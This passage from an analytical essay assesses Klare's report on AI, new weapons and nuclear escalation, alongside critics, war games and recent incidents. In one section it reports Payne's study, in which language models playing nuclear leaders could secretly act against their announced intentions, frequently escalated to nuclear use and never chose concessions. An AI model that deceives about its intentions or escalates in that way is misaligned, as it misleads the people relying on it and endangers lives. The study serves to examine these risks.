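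A month later, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared it national policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. The provision carries no penalty. Senator Ed Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and others had introduced a stricter bill in April 2023 that would have denied money to any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it never became law.

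In late 2025, more than a hundred states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems. The United States and Russia voted against it. The United States had already promised human control, so it probably objected more to the resolution and the forum than to the principle.

There is no evidence that Klare's report caused any of this. The American promise came first, and the commission on AI had recommended it in 2021. The closest connection is that in June 2023 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, chose the Arms Control Association's annual meeting to offer Russia and China arms-control talks without preconditions. He also suggested there that the five recognised nuclear powers agree to keep a human in the loop. He may have picked a friendly audience for a policy the White House already had.

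Russia refused Sullivan's offer outright while the United States was arming Ukraine. Chinese officials discussed arms control with American officials in Washington in November 2023, but China broke off the talks in July 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. The two governments also held a separate meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Unofficial contacts were a little more durable. American and Chinese experts, some of them former officials, held Track 1.5 nuclear talks in Shanghai in March 2024, the first in five years.

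Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START on 21 February 2023, two weeks after the report appeared, but said Russia would keep to its limits. In September 2025 he offered to observe them for one more year after the treaty expired. Donald Trump called this a good idea but made no agreement, and when the treaty expired in February 2026 he said he wanted a new and better one. In a speech that July, the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Kimball warned that Russia and the United States might now enlarge their arsenals for the first time in decades. There was one modest gain in February 2026, when American and Russian negotiators meeting in Abu Dhabi agreed to restore a high-level military channel.

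The end of New START removed the only limit on any hypersonic weapon, since the treaty had counted Avangard as part of Russia's long-range forces. No moratorium on testing replaced it. In August 2025, Russia also dropped its years-old promise not to be the first to deploy the ground-launched missiles once banned by the INF Treaty.

In November 2024, Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, Oreshnik, with conventional warheads at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. It told Washington about thirty minutes beforehand through the nuclear risk reduction channel, which was the nearest thing to a warning about an ambiguous missile in this period. The notice suggests that Moscow shared Klare's concern that such a launch could be misread, at least in this case. But the United States was not the target, so the notice is weak evidence of what Russia would do in a war with NATO.

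The United States moved away from Klare's advice on command systems. In October 2024 the head of American nuclear forces spoke of the potential for "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities", according to the Arms Control Association. His successor said in March 2026 that AI was "integral" to the command's mission of analysing large amounts of data. Neither officer proposed giving AI authority over launching weapons, but they did not describe limits on decision-support systems either.

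Such software could be useful. Agahi (2026) reports in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans to combine data from satellites, radars and other sources to find threats that analysts might miss. Similar tools could compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles, or detect a failed sensor. Faulty equipment has caused several nuclear false alarms, so a general ban could make mistakes more likely. Agahi still worries that officials will rely too heavily on assessments that lack political context. A limit on software that recommends responses, but not on software that checks sensors, would address both concerns better than Klare's broad wording.

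Formal rule-making advanced only on autonomous weapons. The UN General Assembly passed a resolution on them every year from 2023 to 2025 but did not open treaty negotiations. On 21 November 2026, after thirteen years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to start developing international rules. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that experts have two years to draft a text. Governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

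The convention exists mainly to protect civilians and spare soldiers needless suffering, so rules drafted under it may do little to protect missile submarines and mobile launchers.

### What the association wanted in 2026

By 2026 the association was concentrating on AI. That September, Kimball set out its demands in Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). He called the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on definitions and have no way to hold one another to it. The nuclear-armed states also have not held sustained discussions on how each would apply it. He wants the major nuclear-armed states to make a formal, preferably binding, commitment to effective human control.

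Kimball also wants technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would stop AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear use. Klare's report had already raised the idea, citing the AI commission's proposal for "automated escalation tripwires" and Paul Scharre's comparison with the circuit breakers that halt trading on stock exchanges. A firebreak is more specific than a promise to keep a human in the loop, and engineers could test it. But a government would have to trust that its rival had installed the same safeguards and would leave them switched on during a war.

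His other demands are that governments move away from plans for prompt retaliation and agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. Biden's 2022 review had rejected a sole-purpose policy as too risky. Klare did not include such a policy among his five steps, though he noted that the Obama administration had once hoped to adopt one.

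## How the report was received and how its argument has held up

The first press coverage of *Assessing the Dangers*, in DefenseScoop and Common Dreams, reported Klare's argument without testing it or quoting a critic. DefenseScoop's *Unchecked military adoption of emerging technologies comes with catastrophic risks, report warns* set out his five steps and his worries about JADC2. It also quoted his comparison with the two world wars, when, he writes, the major powers rushed new weapons into use before considering the consequences. The reporter credited the Pentagon with a 2022 plan for responsible AI, then gave Klare's reply that this was too little. Common Dreams supported him with a 2018 RAND Corporation warning that armed forces might use AI before it was mature, or that a rival might overestimate what it could do.

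Klare (2023) returned to the subject that October in *The Race to Amass the Most Drones Will Only Bring Us Closer*, a response to the Replicator Initiative. Under this plan, the Pentagon would offset China's greater numbers with swarms of cheap, expendable autonomous craft. Klare doubted that American industry could deliver them soon. The Navy had been paying for a very large uncrewed submarine since 2019 and had not received a finished one. But he expected China and Russia to build swarms too, and cited a Russian plan to raise drone output from about 13,000 a year to 35,500 after 2030. In the war he imagined, two roughly equal forces destroy each other until one side faces catastrophic defeat and is tempted to use nuclear weapons.

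In the report's routes to nuclear war, a government usually fires because it has misread an attack, whereas in the article the losing side understands its position and escalates on purpose. Klare's evidence was two tabletop exercises from 2022 about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The Center for Strategic and International Studies barred its players from using nuclear weapons. The Center for a New American Security allowed them, and the team playing China, which was losing, made nuclear threats and finally set off a weapon near Hawaii.

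Klare concedes that neither exercise dealt specifically with autonomous weapons. The exercises support the claim that a nuclear power might escalate rather than lose, but that would be just as true of a war without drones, so they don't show that swarms make escalation more likely.

### What a scenario can establish

Klare reasons from scenarios and expert opinion, without experiments or probability estimates of his own. This method is common in the field, partly because two nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war that researchers could study. A good scenario can show how a nuclear war could start and where a government might prevent it, but not how likely that sequence of events is.

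Detailed scenarios also tend to sound more probable than they are, because each extra step is one more thing that has to happen. In Klare's usual sequence, an attack hits a system that serves nuclear forces, and the victim misreads it, decides that it is about to lose its nuclear weapons, and fires them. If each step had a 50 percent chance once the previous one had happened, the whole sequence would have one chance in sixteen. The real odds are unknown and may be far lower. Still, one chance in sixteen of nuclear war every time great powers fought would be terrible, so calling his scenarios improbable does not answer Klare's argument. It would have helped if he had said which steps he thought least likely, since his critics mostly dispute the last one.

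### Does technology matter more than politics?

Matthew Kroenig, a professor at Georgetown University, thinks that much of this literature asks the wrong question. He wrote *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?* (2021) more than a year before Klare's report, so he was responding to the analysts on whom Klare relies, including Acton. He criticizes them for imagining two identical nuclear powers and asking how a new weapon would affect them. He argues that the user's aims are what matter, since bakers and arsonists both use fire.

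In his view, the United States and its allies are satisfied with the international order and would use new weapons to defend it. Russia and China want to change it, so a military advantage might tempt them to attack a neighbour. He notes that Moscow started 13 of the 17 Cold War crises between the Soviet Union and its nuclear-armed opponents. He therefore wants democracies to keep their technological lead, deny the technology to Russia and China, and negotiate arms control mainly to preserve the present balance of power.

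Kroenig and Klare are partly answering different questions, since Kroenig asks what would start a great-power war and Klare asks what might happen once it had started. In Kroenig's worst case, Russia or China attacks an American ally, the United States comes to its defence, and the fighting turns nuclear. Most of Klare's scenarios take place in that kind of war. If an American missile hit a command post shared by China's nuclear and conventional forces, China would be just as unsure which forces were the target, whichever side had started the war. Kroenig's remedy also gives Moscow and Beijing little reason to sign any agreement, because it is meant to stop them from improving their position.

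Kroenig's stronger objection is to "use it or lose it", Klare's argument that governments would fire their weapons because they expect to lose them otherwise. Kroenig calls this a false dilemma, since a state in a crisis has many options besides launching a nuclear attack and waiting to be disarmed by one. The argument also assumes that a government would deliberately choose the riskiest and most damaging option it has. The best reply is that a leader only has to believe for a few minutes that there are no other options. But Klare's argument then depends on panic or error, which are harder to predict than a rational incentive to shoot first.

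Kroenig also argues that clear nuclear superiority may be safer than parity, because equally matched rivals are less sure who would win and so find it harder to settle disputes. He may be right about how wars begin, but once a war is under way, the weaker side would have more reason to fear for its second-strike forces.

### Could the same weapons make war less likely?

Amy Nelson is more optimistic about the weapons themselves. In *Ceci N'Est Pas Une Nuke?* (2025), she assessed cyberweapons, hypersonic gliders, armed drones and autonomous weapons by asking whether each helps the defender more than the attacker, and whether a rival can tell if it is for defence or attack. Both questions come from the theory of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself frighten another. She found that all four could contribute to strategic stability.

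Three of Nelson's four technologies are also on Klare's list, so she challenges his wider thesis directly. But she expects the benefits mainly where the weapons spread alongside arms control that limits their qualities rather than their numbers. By late 2026 governments had agreed to very little arms control of that kind. Klare's complaint about warhead ambiguity is also that rivals cannot tell one weapon from another. They disagree more about how dangerous the weapons inherently are than about what governments should do. Nelson also leaves out automated command, the technology on Klare's list that has advanced most visibly since he wrote.

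The Texas National Security Review's 2026 roundtable comes closer to Klare's view. In its introduction, *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) describe the contributors as collectively pessimistic about the short to medium term. They repeat several of Klare's concerns, including attacks on shared sensors and trust in machine judgement, but discuss psychology more than he does. People under time pressure rely on mental shortcuts and make large, systematic errors, which may not cancel out. This psychological argument is the strongest support for the weak last step in Klare's sequence, and it partly answers Kroenig.

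Trinkunas and Lin also give the other side a better hearing than Klare did. They suggest three ways in which new technology might help:

- Defenders could deceive the sensors that hunt for their mobile missiles, or put up so many small satellites that an attacker could not blind them.
- Precise conventional weapons could give a government something to use short of nuclear weapons.
- States without nuclear weapons could use drones and missiles to make an invasion by a nuclear power very costly, and so have less reason to build a bomb.

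A conventional missile that can do a nuclear weapon's job lets its owner strike without using nuclear weapons, but it can also destroy an enemy's nuclear forces. An attacker might be more tempted to launch such a strike if it expects the victim to hesitate before answering a non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons.

Biden and Xi's 2024 statement covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Trinkunas and Lin mistakenly treat it as a deal to keep AI out of the nuclear command system altogether.

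### Fear or overconfidence?

In most of Klare's scenarios, the danger comes from fear, but the most relevant war game suggests that he should have worried at least as much about confidence. Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer published its results in 2023 as *Hacking Nuclear Stability*. The 580 players acted as leaders in a crisis between two nuclear-armed states. The researchers varied whether a team could hack the enemy's NC3 and whether it knew of a weakness in its own.

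The researchers found that overconfidence was a larger danger than fear. Teams that had a way into the enemy's network trusted it too much, which encouraged them to attack the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively. Teams with a vulnerable network had no immediate incentive to use their nuclear weapons early, but they tended to hand launch authority to subordinates or to automated systems, which created a slower risk.

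This war-game finding goes against Klare's account of how a government reacts to discovering malware in its command system. It does support his proposal to keep cyberweapons out of NC3, but for a different reason, since a pledge would take away the tool that made players overconfident. It also fits his concern about automation, although here automation is a result of the cyber threat rather than a separate danger. As in any war game, the players knew that nobody would die, which may have made them bolder, calmer, or both.

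Marina Favaro and Heather Williams were working along similar lines in *False Sense of Supremacy* (2023), an article on new technologies, the war in Ukraine and nuclear escalation. They submitted it four months before Klare's report appeared, so it did not begin as a reply to him. A false sense of supremacy would mislead an attacker in any of Klare's scenarios. An attacker who feels sure of a quick, clean, conventional win is more likely to hit the shared radar, and the frightened government on the other side then has to work out what the attack means. Klare describes that government's problem much better than he describes the attacker's overconfidence.

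### Language models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London (2026) replaced the human players with language models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announced intention. The thirty possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

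Payne also built in accidents, a simple version of inadvertent escalation. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and disclosed the mistake only to that model.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

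These percentages rest on small numbers, because each model played only fourteen times, counting both sides of the game against its own copy. GPT-5.2's 14 per cent represents two games, and in both an accident turned a lesser nuclear action into all-out war. Gemini's 7 per cent represents one game, the only one in which a model deliberately chose all-out war. It did so by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike, which is very close to Klare's basic sequence.

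Deadlines seem to have mattered a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight of its games with a time limit, but in only one of its six games without one. This bears only indirectly on Klare's argument about time pressure, because the model was facing defeat when time ran out rather than having ten minutes to identify an incoming missile. Payne also acknowledges that he could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with.

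Nuclear threats did little to calm the other side, which stepped back only a quarter of the time after a nuclear-level action. No model ever picked any of the eight concession options, even when losing badly.

None of this is good evidence of what a president would do. The models were playing a game with no real stakes, and newer models have since replaced them. A 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, which Payne cites, found that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. The results are more relevant to decision-support systems. If a model that drafts options for a commander seldom considers concessions, the commander may not see any, and leaving the final decision to a human would not fix that.

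### Automation as a threat

Klare thinks governments will automate their command systems because they are short of time. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz found another possible motive in an experiment with British members of parliament and the public, described in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026). In the hypothetical scenario, Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack on any NATO country that helps Estonia. When Russia had automated the threat, respondents found it more credible and were more willing to back down.

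The reason is an old problem in nuclear strategy. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when the war would destroy the country making the threat, because its leader could always back down. Giving the decision to a machine makes the threat more believable. The Soviet Perimeter system was meant to ensure retaliation after an attack on the Soviet Union, whereas this threat would protect a conquest.

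The wording of such a survey can easily produce the result. Respondents in the first study read that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), the underlying paper, explains that a real system might well have an override. For that reason, and to give their hypothesis a harder test, the researchers dropped the sentence from their second study, which surveyed about 1,060 British adults in February 2024.

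Survey respondents also accept what the scenario tells them. A real government would have to convince its enemy that the machine existed and that nobody could switch it off, and then accept the consequences of the machine's errors. Even so, the experiment suggests that a government may be tempted to automate because it sees an advantage in doing so. Klare missed this temptation, and his proposals assume that governments will see automation as a shared danger.

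### The Chinese ship

The closest thing to a real case of Klare's fourth route became public on 18 September 2026. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) wrote for CNN that an intelligence report had circulated in the American armed forces that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning to intercept the ship.

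Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, relays CNN's account that an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, so it looked like any other. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked at the underlying evidence and stopped the operation.

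CNN relied on four unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. One source said the false report "almost started a war". Biddle (2026) turned this into the headline of an article for The Intercept, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, and wrote that the episode could have led to human extinction.

The known facts support a narrower claim, that American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a false report. A boarding might have led to shooting and then to war, but only if China had chosen to respond with force, and both governments would have had many chances to stop. CNN's account involves no nuclear forces on either side.

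Even so, the incident supports Klare on automation bias. People acted on the chatbot's wrong information because it arrived in a familiar format, even though the chatbot had no authority over any weapon. People also caught the error, as Petrov had in 1983, but only after the operation had begun. The incident also complicates Kroenig's argument. He had found it extremely difficult to imagine the United States using new technology to attack Russia or China. A boarding falls well short of that, but the United States, a satisfied power, came close to using force against a Chinese ship by mistake.

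It also suggests that Klare and many arms-control proposals concentrate on too small a part of the system, since a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons would not have covered the analyst's chatbot. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026), Scharre and Depp wrote that AI in nuclear operations was "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was more interested in using AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

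### Wars that did not turn nuclear

Since the report appeared, several attacks have come close to the kind Klare fears. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones struck a radar at Armavir, in southern Russia, that detects incoming nuclear missiles, and Ukraine targeted another near Orsk. Russia's published nuclear doctrine allowed it to use nuclear weapons in response to attacks that would disrupt its ability to retaliate with them. American officials told Kyiv they were worried, but Russia did not use nuclear weapons.

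On 1 June 2025 Ukraine launched more than a hundred small drones from trucks that its agents had smuggled into Russia, and hit long-range bombers at several air bases. Ukraine said it had damaged 41 aircraft, while American officials thought the number was about half that. Some of the bombers were of a type that carries nuclear cruise missiles. Russia responded with further conventional attacks on Ukraine.

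These cases show that a nuclear power can lose part of its warning system or second-strike forces without using nuclear weapons in response. That counts against any claim that such attacks lead almost automatically to nuclear war, though Klare never claimed this. The cases were also less dangerous than the ones he had in mind. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow had little reason to think that a nuclear first strike would follow, and Russia still had its submarines and land-based missiles. If the United States had hit the same radar during a war in the Baltic, Russian officers would have had much more reason to fear a first strike.

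The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is a better test because both countries have nuclear weapons. For four days they attacked each other with missiles, aircraft and large numbers of drones. Indian missiles hit Nur Khan air base near Rawalpindi, not far from the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. This is an example of target ambiguity, because Pakistani officers could have taken the strike for the start of an attack on their nuclear command. There were reports that Pakistan's prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons, but the defence minister then denied this. The two sides agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May.

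The ceasefire in South Asia is consistent with two readings of the fighting. One is that nuclear weapons kept the war small. Under what strategists call the stability-instability paradox, two sides that are sure neither will start a nuclear war may feel freer to fight a conventional one. Trinkunas and Lin think something similar may be happening in Ukraine, where new weapons have had large effects on the battlefield but have not so far contributed to nuclear escalation, though they say it is too early to be sure. The other reading of the South Asian fighting is that it stopped because it was becoming too dangerous, and that a fifth or sixth day might have gone differently.

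Counting cases can't settle the matter either, because three cases give little indication of whether the risk of nuclear use is low or very high. If each carried the same, independent risk, three cases without nuclear use would still be consistent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a risk as high as 63 per cent each time. Nobody thinks the risk was anywhere near that high.

It would be more useful to know how the people in charge understood the attacks, including whether anyone in Moscow thought the Armavir strike was an American operation and whether Pakistan moved any warheads. Those records are secret and may stay so for a long time. Anyone counting only nuclear explosions would see one night of the Cuban missile crisis as a success for deterrence. Trinkunas and Lin, drawing on Scott Sagan's history of nuclear accidents, recount that a bear at the fence of a Minnesota base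 set off alarms across the region that night. At an airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm for the start of a war sounded by mistake, and an officer realised the error before nuclear-armed interceptors took off.
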